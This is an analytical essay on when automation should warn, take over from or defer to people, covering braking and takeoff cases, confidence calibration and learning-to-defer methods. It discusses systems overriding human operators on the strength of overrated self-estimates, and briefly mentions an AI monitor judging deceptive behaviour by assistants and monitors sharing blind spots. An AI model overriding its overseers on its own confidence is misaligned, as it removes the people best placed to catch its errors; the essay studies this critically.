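Trust affects this calculation through r. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a driver on a dark road whose car warns of an obstacle ahead. The driver sees nothing and cannot check the warning, so whether they slow down depends largely on whether they trust it. If they distrust it without good reason, r is low and the case for automatic braking is stronger, as the third row shows.

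In the last row, the distrust is justified, because drivers have learned to ignore an alarm that is nearly always false. This makes warnings less useful, which favours automatic braking, but the same false alarms would also make the car brake needlessly more often. The second effect is larger here. The share of drivers who ignore a warning can rise only from 30% to 100%, which slightly more than triples the benefit of braking, while the number of false brakings has no such limit. Fixing the detector is therefore a better remedy than making the car brake for drivers who ignore its warnings.

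"False" also covers more than one kind of error. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms, which occur at random and make no sense to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which occur when the algorithm classifies a situation as hazardous but the driver does not. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that no single threshold will suit all drivers, because they differ in skill and in how they perceive risk. A cautious driver might therefore find some of the 99 false brakings reasonable. Reducing unnecessary interventions may require adjusting the threshold to the driver, whereas reducing random errors requires better sensors.

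### When a warning is the best choice

The threshold is part of a more general method for deciding when a machine should act on its own. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied the method to LookOut, a program that analysed emails and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the service or does not, and the program either acts or does not. Horvitz gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The expected values of acting and of not acting are both straight lines when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service. The two choices are equally good at the probability where the lines cross, and the program should act above it.

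LookOut also had the middle option of asking the user. A collision warning is similarly a middle option between doing nothing and braking, and it has its own threshold. If the loss from a false warning is w, warning is better than doing nothing when p × r × C is greater than (1 − p)w. As p rises, one might expect the best choice to move from doing nothing to warning and then to braking.

That sequence does not always occur. The two thresholds together imply that a warning is the best choice at some value of p only if r is greater than w / (w + d), which is the harm of a false warning divided by the harm of a false braking. If a false braking is ten times as harmful as a false warning, warnings are worth giving only if they work more than 10% of the time. Below that, the best choice goes straight from doing nothing to braking. This may happen when a driver is inattentive and has half a second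 to spare, because almost nobody could respond in time.

Asking is less risky in an office than on the road, because LookOut could wait for an answer and give up if none came. A driver who doesn't answer may have seen the hazard and be about to brake, or may be asleep.

### Do the two judgments fail independently?

Inagaki and Sheridan multiply the probabilities for the traffic and the driver, which is correct only if errors in the two judgments are independent. They don't test this assumption, but it matters little for braking. If the computer recognises 95% of hazards and 99% of inactive drivers, the chance that it gets both right must lie between 94% and 95%, however the errors are related. The rate of false brakings cannot exceed the rate of false hazards, so there can be at most 100 false brakings in 100,000 safe episodes, compared with 99 if the errors are independent.

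The assumption matters much more for lane changes. Inagaki and Sheridan call one kind of unnecessary intervention negligible because the computer would have to detect both a lane change that the driver does not intend and a danger that does not exist. Suppose the first error has a probability of 5% and the second 0.1%. If the errors are independent, both occur once in 20,000 cases. If the second never happens without the first, both occur once in 1,000 cases, twenty times as often.

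A common cause could easily link the two errors. On a bend, for example, the driver's steering might look like the start of a lane change while the rear sensor assigns a following car to the wrong lane. A manufacturer that measured the two error rates separately, on straight roads, would underestimate how often the errors occur together.

In the braking case, the computer's misses may also depend on the driver's. The model uses the same detection rate for every hazard, but the hazards that drivers miss may be harder for sensors to detect too, for instance in fog. Suppose the computer recognises 95% of hazards overall but only 70% of those that drivers miss. Automatic braking then prevents 69% of the accidents in question instead of 94%, and warnings prevent 49% instead of 66%. Braking still prevents more accidents, but it is now the better choice only if the extra cost of a false braking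 stays below about 1/480 of the cost of an accident. Engineers therefore need to measure detection in the conditions where drivers miss hazards, because a good average can hide a poor result there.

### Time pressure

Designers of warnings face a dilemma about timing, which Jones describes for collision warnings in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*. An earlier warning gives the driver more time to respond, but it is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor may be wrong or the danger may pass.

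Automatic braking can wait longer than a warning can, because it doesn't need to leave time for a person to notice and react. Suppose waiting makes false hazards ten times rarer and cuts the share of warned drivers who respond from 70% to 20%. Both changes favour taking over, and in the earlier illustration they raise the limit on the extra harm of a false braking from 1/350 of an accident to about 1/13.

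That comparison is unfair to warnings, however, because they don't have to come so late. A car can warn early, then brake late if the driver still hasn't responded. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) describes this as part of a layered design, which first helps the driver perceive the situation, then gives an alert, and intervenes only if the problem persists or little time remains. An early response by the driver is still valuable because late braking may only reduce the speed of impact. If late braking always prevented the crash, the early warning would not save anyone else.

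Inagaki also considers whether automatic brakes might make drivers careless. Japanese regulators had this worry, and the country's systems at the time were designed to make collisions less severe rather than prevent them. In the model, carelessness would increase the number of hazards that drivers miss and so reduce the benefit of the brakes. Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on emergency brakes, because the brakes work for only a few seconds. That gives drivers no useful free time, and a driver who found the brakes inadequate would have no time to step in. The argument is plausible for sensible drivers, but it includes no evidence of how drivers actually behave.

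The time available varies a great deal between vehicles. Inagaki (2006), in *Design of human–machine interactions in light of domain-dependence of human-centered automation*, compares three warning systems:

- A system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision tells them to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, and expects a response within 5 seconds.
- A system that warns pilots of high ground ahead gives its urgent warning about 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact.
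- A collision warning in a car comes a few seconds before impact at most.

Airline pilots are also better trained than most drivers, so a rule that the person must always be in command may suit an airliner better than a car.

More time does not guarantee a response. In the 2005 paper, Inagaki recounts that two airliners collided over southern Germany in 2002 after one crew descended despite its warning system's instruction to climb. In 2005, a container ship struck a fishing boat off Hokkaido, reportedly after the officers on watch failed to act on a collision alarm. Some combat aircraft have a system that takes over if the pilot does not respond to an instruction to pull up. It flies the aircraft away from the ground and then hands control back.

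Drivers often fail to respond too. Inagaki cites a Japanese analysis of 359 head-on and rear-end collisions between 1993 and 2001, in which 37.9% of drivers neither braked nor steered. The sample leaves out drivers who reacted in time to avoid a collision, so it can't be used to estimate how many would ignore a warning. But it does show that in many crashes the driver makes no attempt to avoid the collision, and automatic braking has the most to offer in those cases.

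Inagaki and Hiroshi Furukawa compared three designs in 3,000 simulated runs of a car using adaptive cruise control. When the car ahead braked hard, the first design only sounded an alert, the second braked if the driver did not respond within a set time, and the third sounded the alert and braked at once. The simulated drivers became less vigilant when driving had been peaceful and the cruise control had worked well. The alert-only design led to significantly more collisions than the other two, and immediate braking led to none. The drivers were simulated using a model with five psychological states, from inactive to overexcited, so the result depends on how realistically that model represents loss of attention.

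### Aborting a takeoff

During a takeoff, the right choice can change within seconds. If an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway, the pilot must either stop or continue into the air. The choice depends on a speed called V1, which the crew calculates for each takeoff from factors such as the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway. Below V1, the pilot should abort because there is still room to stop. At or above V1, the pilot should continue, because the aircraft can take off safely on the remaining engine but may run off the end of the runway if the pilot tries to stop.

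The rule is simple but hard to apply. Inagaki explains in the 2003 chapter on adaptive automation that the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to abort, and pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure, and the alert may be false. According to an American analysis of accidents between 1959 and 1990 in which aircraft overran the runway after an aborted takeoff, 58% happened because pilots wrongly aborted above V1.

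Inagaki modelled the expected loss from each choice once an alert has sounded. The model allows for false alerts, mistaken judgments by the pilot, hesitation, and the cost of a wrong or late decision. In a paper published in 2000, Inagaki proved that, under these assumptions, neither full automation nor leaving every decision to the pilot is best. The answer depends on speed:

- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
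- Almost at V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the alert is genuine.
- In between, the choice depends on the circumstances.

The same considerations apply as in the braking example. At low speed the pilot has time to assess the alert, and a mistaken takeover would override someone who could have corrected the error. Near V1 a pilot who hesitates may start to brake too late, so leaving them in charge becomes more dangerous. A false alert also does less harm once the aircraft has reached V1, because the computer should continue the takeoff whether or not an engine has failed.

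An "engine failure" warning adds to the pilot's difficulty because it means "stop" before V1 and "continue" after it, so the pilot has to take the speed into account before acting. Inagaki concluded that a pilot who is to keep authority throughout needs a display that shows "go" or "abort".

Inagaki, Takae and Neville Moray tested this in a simulator of a twin-engine aircraft. They compared the two displays, and also manual control with a mode in which the computer could take over and continue the takeoff when it calculated that the pilot could no longer start to abort before V1. The clearer display significantly reduced overruns, but some still occurred under manual control. None occurred when the computer could take over. With a better message, the pilot doesn't have to interpret it, but still has to read it, decide and move the throttles in the time left.

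## What happens when the system is wrong about its own correctness?

The case for a takeover is circular when it rests on the machine's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Suppose a program examines a scan, puts the probability of a tumour at 70%, and answers "tumour" with 70% confidence. In a yes-or-no task, a program that always gives the more likely answer never reports less than 50% confidence in it. So whenever a doctor disagrees, the program's own figures imply that the doctor is probably wrong.

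An allocation rule can still use the self-estimate, for example by comparing the program's 70% confidence with a doctor's 85% accuracy and leaving the scan to the doctor. But the 70% comes from the same evidence as the answer, so it cannot expose a fault in that evidence. Judging whether the doctor was right to reject this particular answer takes evidence that the program did not use to reach it, such as a biopsy result or the program's record on similar patients. Research on trust has the same problem. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that assessing whether people's trust is appropriate requires independent evidence of how the system performs. That study had no such evidence, so it had to rely on users' own judgments of whether their trust was appropriate.

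### Why overrating leads to takeovers

Papers such as *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021), on human-robot teams, and *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) define under-trust in terms of a system's true reliability. A working system has only its own estimate of that reliability, so any error in the estimate moves the line between too much trust and too little.

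The table shows what happens when a machine is right 70% of the time but rates itself at 90%.

| Person expects the machine to be right | True state | System's classification |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | Under-trust | Under-trust, by three times the true amount |
| 70% | Appropriate trust | Under-trust |
| 80% | Over-trust | Under-trust |
| 95% | Over-trust | Over-trust, by a fifth of the true amount |

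The person who expects 80% already trusts the machine too much, but the method in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* would respond with "trust repair", an attempt to raise their trust further. A system that overrates itself can miss over-trust, and any false finding it makes is of under-trust. If the rule is to take tasks from people who under-trust the system, all these false findings favour a takeover. A system that underrates itself errs the other way and hands back work that it would have done better.

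Overestimating a system's reliability does harm when it ranks the machine above a person who is better at the task. In Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, an inspection system that rated itself at 95% in good weather, instead of the true 88%, would still have ranked correctly above the average person, so the error would not have changed who did the task. But if the system had kept using its good-weather figure in the storm, it would have counted every manual inspection as under-trust. Taking over would then have removed the task only from people who had noticed the problem, and accuracy would have fallen from 79% to 50%.

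### When the person and the machine disagree

Overriding a person matters only when the two disagree, and a machine's accuracy in disagreements can be much lower than its accuracy overall. Take a yes-or-no task in which the system is right with probability a and the person with probability b, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

- the system is right and the person wrong with probability a(1 − b);
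- the person is right and the system wrong with probability b(1 − a).

Suppose the system is 90% accurate on a yes-or-no task, the person is 80% accurate, and their errors are independent. The system is right and the person wrong in 18% of all cases, and the reverse is true in 8%. When they disagree, the system is right in 18 out of 26 cases, or 69%. This is lower than 90% because disagreement from a fairly accurate person is evidence against the system's answer, and the system did not use that evidence.

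Now suppose the system rates itself at 90% but is really 80% accurate, and the person is 85% accurate. Over 1,000 cases:

| | Implied by the self-estimate | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 220 | 290 |
| System right | 135 | 120 |
| Person right | 85 | 170 |
| System's share | 61% | 41% |
| Effect of always overriding | 50 more correct answers | 50 fewer |

If the system overrides the person whenever they disagree, the team gains a(1 − b) in accuracy and loses b(1 − a), where a is the system's accuracy and b is the person's. The net gain is a − b, so overriding makes the team more accurate than the person alone only if the system really is the more accurate of the two. More simply, the system's answer always stands under this rule, so the team is exactly as accurate as the system alone.

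The 290 disagreements in the table are also a warning sign, because the self-estimate implies only 220. A system could notice this surplus without learning any outcomes, but it could not tell from the surplus whose accuracy is lower than expected. If the system keeps its estimate of its own accuracy at 90%, it can explain the 290 disagreements by concluding that the person is only 76% accurate, which makes the case for taking over look even stronger.

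#### Correlated errors and unequal costs

A blurred image can mislead both parties, so errors are seldom independent. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, write the chance that both are wrong as

e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the 290 disagreements in the example shrink to about 147, of which the system is right in 49 and wrong in 99. Overriding still costs 50 correct answers, because correlation removes equal numbers of good and bad overrides. The rule that the system must be the more accurate party survives. But the system's share of disagreements falls from 41% to 33%, while its self-estimate now implies 72%, so correlation makes each override look safer and turn out worse.

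When one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, the correlation between the system's errors and the person's can change whether the system should override. A 90% accurate system working with an 80% accurate person makes 2.25 good overrides for every bad one if their errors are independent, and six if the correlation is 0.5. Overriding is worthwhile as long as a bad override does less than 2.25 times as much harm as leaving the person's mistake uncorrected, or less than six times as much in the correlated case. Unequal harms can also justify letting the less accurate party override the other. In the table, the system makes 120 good overrides and 170 bad ones, which is still worthwhile if an uncorrected mistake does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a bad override. Emergency braking can meet that condition, depending on the harm threshold worked out earlier.

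A single accuracy figure can also cover two very different kinds of disagreement. Suppose again that the system is 90% accurate and the person 80%, that each is as accurate in hazardous situations as in safe ones, and that one case in ten contains a hazard. When only the system reports a hazard, it is right just 20% of the time. When only the person reports one, the system is right 95% of the time. The system is right in 69% of all disagreements, but a car that brakes for hazards will override its driver only in the first kind, where it is usually wrong.

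### Calibration and discrimination

If a team always uses the same member's answer when the person and the system disagree, it can't outperform the better of the two. To do so, it must decide case by case whose answer to use, which rarely works. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which teams of people and AI outperformed both members only about 30% of the time. To choose well, an allocation rule needs confidence figures that differ between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong.

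*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) separates calibration from discrimination, which it calls metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination means that right answers tend to carry higher confidence than wrong ones.

A system can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. Imagine two systems that are each right in 80% of cases, working with a person who is right 75% of the time on every kind of case. One system reports 80% confidence every time. That figure is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish one case from another, so the best rule assigns every case to the system and gets 80% right. The other system reports 95% for half the cases and 65% for the rest, and both figures are accurate. Assigning the 95% cases to the system and the rest to the person gets 85% right overall.

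The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5, confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and at 1, every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Li and Steyvers varied the AUROC of a simulated assistant in an experiment with 110 people. Participants watched a three-second animation of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. They then saw the assistant's answer and confidence, and could change their own answer.

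| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUROC | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The 55% accurate assistant was no better at the task than the people it advised, yet it helped them more than three assistants that were right 66% of the time. This is because someone who follows it whenever it is right, and uses their own judgment in the other 45% of cases, should be right about 81% of the time. Participants saw the right answer after every trial, so they could learn what the confidence figures meant. People who get no feedback would probably benefit less.

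Calibration is much easier to repair than discrimination, the ability to separate cases the system gets right from those it gets wrong. Recalibration replaces each confidence figure with the frequency of correct answers in past cases, so a figure of 90% becomes 70% if the system was right 70% of the time at that level. The standard methods barely change how cases are ranked, so they cannot give a system discrimination it lacks.

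Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had the language model GPT-5-mini judge whether AI assistants in 306 transcripts were behaving deceptively, and it was right 77% of the time. They measured its confidence partly by how often it gave the same answer when asked 20 times. Recalibration cut the average gap between this confidence and actual accuracy from about 25 percentage points to 5, but the confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC stayed at 0.51, where 0.5 is chance). Those figures are rough because only 30 of the transcripts had repeated answers, but a confidence score that covered all 306 did no better. On a broader set of 191 questions the best AUROC was 0.81, so the usefulness of the same model's confidence can vary greatly by task.

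### How well current models' confidence tracks correctness

An experiment on research mathematics found the opposite combination, bad calibration with useful discrimination. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of resolving, with a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. After Khaitan and colleagues removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The stated probabilities averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model resolved nine, or 10%.

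The model's probabilities still helped rank the problems by how likely it was to resolve them, with an AUROC of 0.71. It resolved four of the 17 problems to which it had assigned a probability of at least 75%, and five of the other 70. Dividing every probability by six would have made the average about right without changing the ranking. The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of which shared a method, but the overconfidence is too large to be due to chance. A rule that allocated work using the uncorrected probabilities would have chosen the model over a mathematician with a 30% chance of success.

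In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private four-option questions and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing at random while stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

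ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That conclusion is weak, since its score matches the winner's to three decimal places, and the Brier score reflects accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration. The five models below the guessing baseline are better evidence that accuracy and honest confidence can come apart. Some of them answered a reasonable share of the questions correctly, but stated so much confidence in their wrong answers that an allocation rule would have done better without the figures.

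In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right, but underconfident on easy science questions.

To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the real chance from official life tables. For the one-year range, the models' confidence averaged 34%, but the real chance was 10%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better at judging their own accuracy, with 54% confidence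 and 54% accuracy across all ranges, compared with 67% confidence and 53% accuracy for ordinary chat models.

Smaller models can be worse at judging their own correctness. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. This matters for takeovers because a car or a medical device may have to run a small model on its own hardware.

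### Why self-estimates go wrong

A reliability figure can become wrong when conditions change, because it describes a particular group of cases and may not hold for every part of that group. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines calibration relative to a particular way of grouping cases. If a drone always reported its 75% average, that figure would be calibrated over a whole flight that included good weather and a storm, but it would be 13 points too low in the good weather and 25 points too high in the storm. If the next flight were entirely in a storm, the figure would be wrong for every inspection, even though the software hadn't changed.

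**The same faulty input can affect both a system's answer and its confidence in that answer.** If a dirty camera makes a clear road look blocked, the program that detects obstacles will report one, and the program that rates the detection will give it a high rating. Confidence may even rise, because the false obstacle is clearly visible in the image. Several of the accidents in deployed systems described later began with this kind of faulty input. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that a computer could reduce false alarms by waiting to collect more information. This works for random noise, but more measurements from the same camera won't correct for dirt on the lens.

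**Training rewards confidence.** ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, distorts the model's internal probabilities, and that training for reasoning can make models worse at declining unanswerable questions. A model can learn to state better probabilities and still answer when it should not, so the second finding is compatible with the good results of reasoning models on the life-expectancy task.

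Part of the distortion may come from how models report their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that this information is almost unrelated to the confidence they state (cosine similarity below 0.04, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal greatly reduced calibration error, but this requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models usually lack.

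Michael and colleagues' results resemble a well-known pattern in people, who are most overconfident on hard tasks and often underconfident on easy ones. The simplest explanation is that difficulty lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence. A developer who measures reliability on routine cases will get a figure that is too high for difficult ones, and the system's confidence will not fall far enough to compensate. Khaitan and colleagues describe this problem in mathematics, where the model repeatedly treated a plausible first step as a complete proof. It rated one conjecture at 90%, but the proof depended on an inequality that it could not establish.

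### What the person knows and the system cannot observe

Even a system that estimates its own correctness perfectly can allocate tasks badly. Nalisnick and colleagues analyse teams in which a rule assigns each case to a person or a model, both calibrated for some grouping of cases. Assigning a case does not affect anyone's calibration, because whoever receives it answers as usual. But the rule has to identify who is better at each case. They prove that it makes as few errors as possible only if it groups cases finely enough to separate those in which the person is better from the rest. The more specialised the person's expertise, the finer the grouping has to be. A rule that captures the person's judgment in that much detail may leave the person with little to add.

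The requirement becomes impossible to meet when the person uses information the system lacks. For example, a program might correctly diagnose 80% of a group of scans that look alike to it. The doctor knows half of these patients well and is right about 95% of them, but only 60% of the others. The doctor's average is 77.5%, so the best rule available to the program assigns it every scan, and the team gets 80% right. A rule based on which patients the doctor knows well would get 87.5% right. Better calibration would not close this gap, because 80% is already the correct estimate of the program's accuracy. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether the person or the system is more accurate.

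When a system is deciding whether to take over, the person may sometimes reject its answer for a good reason that it cannot detect, because they know something it doesn't. For example, if a doctor rejects a program's answer because she remembers a patient's earlier illness, the data will look the same as if she distrusted the program.

Better calibration may not help when the two answers are combined instead of one being chosen. On photographs that both people and a classifier had labelled, Nalisnick and colleagues varied the classifier's calibration and merged its predictions with the human labels. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combined result. When both parties judge the same picture, the merging method they tested counts the same evidence twice. In a second test, on skin lesions, simulated experts saw only the patient's details while the classifier saw only the image,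 and the best-calibrated classifier did give the best result. They also cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that, even when every party's confidence is calibrated, no fixed rule for combining those confidences, apart from trivial ones, can guarantee doing at least as well as the worst member of the team.

### Remedies and their limits

An independent monitor addresses the circularity most directly, because it checks the system's answer with a different sensor or model and can find faults that the self-estimate cannot. Its value depends on how independent it is. If two monitors each miss 5% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.25% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, Guo and colleagues' formula puts that figure at 2.6%, about ten times as high. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may miss the same errors as the systems they monitor,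 which is likely when both learned from similar data. A takeover removes the person, who is often the most independent monitor available.

A system's past results are another source of outside evidence. Ma and colleagues estimate a person's accuracy from similar cases with known answers, and a designer could estimate the machine's accuracy the same way. Ma and colleagues drew those cases from the AI's training data, but the designer would need cases the machine was not trained on, because a model usually does better on cases it has trained on. The method also helps little when a case is unlike any past case.

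Out-of-range detection is designed to catch such cases. It compares each input with those in the system's tests and blocks a takeover when the difference is too large. In the drone example, a check on the weather would have been enough. The method catches unfamiliar inputs, but it can miss a faulty input that looks ordinary, such as a reading from a speed sensor stuck at a normal cruising speed. It also doesn't show whether the person would do better, since fog that falls outside a camera's tested range will hamper the driver too. Language models show some ability to detect questions outside their knowledge. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked questions that no model could know the answer to, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, and most models appropriately fell back to about 25% confidence. The models were more confident about the exact wording of famous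 books, even though they knew only the subject and not the detail.

A more cautious system uses the lower end of its plausible accuracy range instead of the best estimate. If it got 90 of 100 test cases right, a standard 95% interval puts its true accuracy at no less than about 83%, so it should not override a person who is 85% accurate, even though 90% is the better guess. With 900 right out of 1,000, the lower limit rises to 88% and overriding becomes reasonable. The drawback is that some tasks stay with people who would do them worse. A more serious weakness is that the interval accounts only for chance differences between samples of similar cases. If the test cases were too easy, running more of them narrows the range around the wrong figure and makes the system more likely to take over.

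The last remedy is for the system to abstain, leaving the task with the person whenever its confidence is low. This works only if confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so it would not have helped on Xu and colleagues' deception transcripts. The person also may not do better when the system's confidence is low. On the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini's confidence was lowest for the question type, it was right 38% of the time, while individual members of the public working without help were right only 28% of the time. Experts might have done better.

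A system may also refuse to answer for reasons other than uncertainty. In *ConfidenceBench*, most refusals on questions about the wording of books came from models declining to reproduce copyrighted text. An allocation rule that treated those refusals as signs of ignorance would have misclassified them.

Abstaining works best when someone else is ready to do the task. If a program abstains on a scan, a radiologist can read it the next morning. But if a car's automatic braking abstains and the driver has not seen the obstacle, the car will not brake. A warning is better than silence in that case, because it alerts the driver to what the system has detected and still lets them act on anything the sensors missed.

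## How do algorithms decide who does which task?

*Learning to defer*, a branch of machine learning, trains a program to either answer a case or pass it to a person, whom this literature calls the expert. The training aims to minimise the total mistakes of the program and the expert, so the decision to defer depends on how well each is likely to do. A program that abstains whenever its confidence is low, by contrast, does not account for who will receive the case.

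The older method, rejection learning, charges the program a fixed price for every case it declines. If declining costs 0.2 of an error, the program should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace the fixed price with the expert's own chance of a mistake. They minimise the program's errors on the cases it keeps plus the expert's errors on the cases it passes on, and prove that the best rule is to defer whenever

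P(person right) ≥ P(machine right)

Both probabilities are for the case at hand, and the second is the probability of the program's most likely answer. If consulting the person is as bad as a fraction c of an error, the left side becomes P(person right) − c.

Suppose a program checks three posts for abuse, and consulting a moderator costs 0.05 of an error.

| Post | Machine right | Person right | Person right, minus cost | Who decides |
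|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 85% | Machine |
| B | 70% | 85% | 80% | Person |
| C | 60% | 62% | 57% | Machine |

The program's confidence is lowest on post C, but the moderator is hardly more accurate on it. Sending only C to the moderator gives an expected loss of 0.78 (0.73 from errors plus a 0.05 penalty for consulting), which is worse than the 0.75 from never consulting the moderator. Sending only B reduces the loss to 0.65.

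### Learning the rule from past decisions

The program does not know either probability in advance, so it learns them from past cases. Each training example contains a description of the case, the correct answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The program gives every option a score, the scores add up to 1, and the highest score wins. Training raises the score of the correct answer in each example, and also raises the score of "defer" if the expert got that example right. In the ideal case, the scores settle at:

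- P(answer correct) / (1 + P(person right)) for each ordinary answer;
- P(person right) / (1 + P(person right)) for "defer".

The scores share a denominator, so choosing the highest score gives the same decision as the ideal rule. For post B, the program's best answer scores 0.70/1.85, or 0.38, and "defer" scores 0.85/1.85, or 0.46.

A simpler method trains the model on its own, estimates the expert's accuracy separately and compares the two. Mozannar and Sontag show why this can waste a limited model's capacity. In their example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the model can only separate answers with a straight line. A line fitted to both groups classifies neither well. If the model learns to answer and to defer at the same time, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit its line to the smaller one. But such a model is weakest on the cases the person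 usually handles, so it is a poor substitute when the person is tired or absent.

*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) also cites a finding by Verma and Nalisnick that this training overestimates the expert's accuracy in practice. This can happen because, under the formula above, a "defer" score of s implies that the expert is right with probability s/(1 − s), but nothing in the training keeps s below one half. A score of 0.6 would imply that the expert is right 150% of the time. Training each score instead as a separate yes-or-no question gives better-calibrated estimates.

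Collecting past decisions is expensive, and a rule trained on one person may not suit the next. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) use a few of each expert's decisions to predict where that expert would be right or wrong on the remaining cases, then train the deferral rule on those predictions. On a task with ten kinds of picture, as few as 20 decisions per expert were enough to begin training, and performance approached that of a rule trained on complete records as the number of decisions grew. However, the ten experts were synthetic. Each was always right about eight kinds of picture and always wrong about the other two, a much easier pattern to learn than a real person's mistakes.

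### Taking cases instead of giving them away

In nearly all of this work, the machine can hand cases to a person but cannot take them over. The inequality does not depend on who has the case first, so the same rule could move a case to the machine whenever the machine is more likely to be right. But a machine that wrongly takes a case removes the person who might have noticed its mistake, whereas one that wrongly defers wastes some of a person's time, and the person may still answer correctly.

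A takeover decision can also use different evidence. A deferring program decides before the person has looked at the case, so it has to rely on the person's record with similar cases. By the time of a takeover, the person has often started work. If the person and the program disagree, the rule should use how often the program is right when they disagree, not its overall accuracy.

Interrupting someone also does some harm. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) accounts for this in a method that can move control in both directions. The method adds up a penalty for what happens on the road, a penalty that depends on who is in control, and a penalty for every switch. Suppose the machine would make 0.02 fewer errors per minute than the person, and the penalty for a switch equals that for 0.1 errors. A takeover is then worthwhile only if the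 machine keeps control for more than five minutes, or more than ten if it must later hand the task back.

The method learns how each party drives by observing them, and it outperformed general-purpose learning algorithms in simulations of driving around obstacles. Its basic analysis assumes that neither party drives differently because control has just switched. That is doubtful for a driver who did not expect to regain control.

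Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, restrict the machine more. It can take control only if the person agrees, while the person can override it unilaterally. Their planner compares the expected future cost under each party and allows for people who fail to step in. If p is the chance that an intended override happens, overriding is worthwhile when the future saving exceeds the person's switching cost divided by p. With a switching cost of 1, an alert person with a p of 0.8 should override when the saving exceeds 1.25, but a tired person with a p of 0.25 should override only when it exceeds 4. The planner had lower costs than permanent human or machine control when it regulated a small drone's altitude, but Banik and Hovakimyan have not yet calibrated p on real operators.

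### Referral under workload

The deferral rule treats each case separately, but people make more mistakes when they have too many cases. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) accounts for this by having the automation examine a whole batch of cases before it decides how many to send to a person and which ones.

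Each case gets a *referral index*, which is the expected cost if the machine decides it minus the expected cost if the person does. The person's expected cost on a case depends on how many cases they receive. For a given number of referrals w, the machine therefore computes every index and refers the w cases with the highest values. It repeats this for every permitted w and chooses the one that reduces total expected cost the most. Kaza and colleagues prove that this procedure minimises expected cost under their model, in which cases are independent and the person's accuracy depends only on the load.

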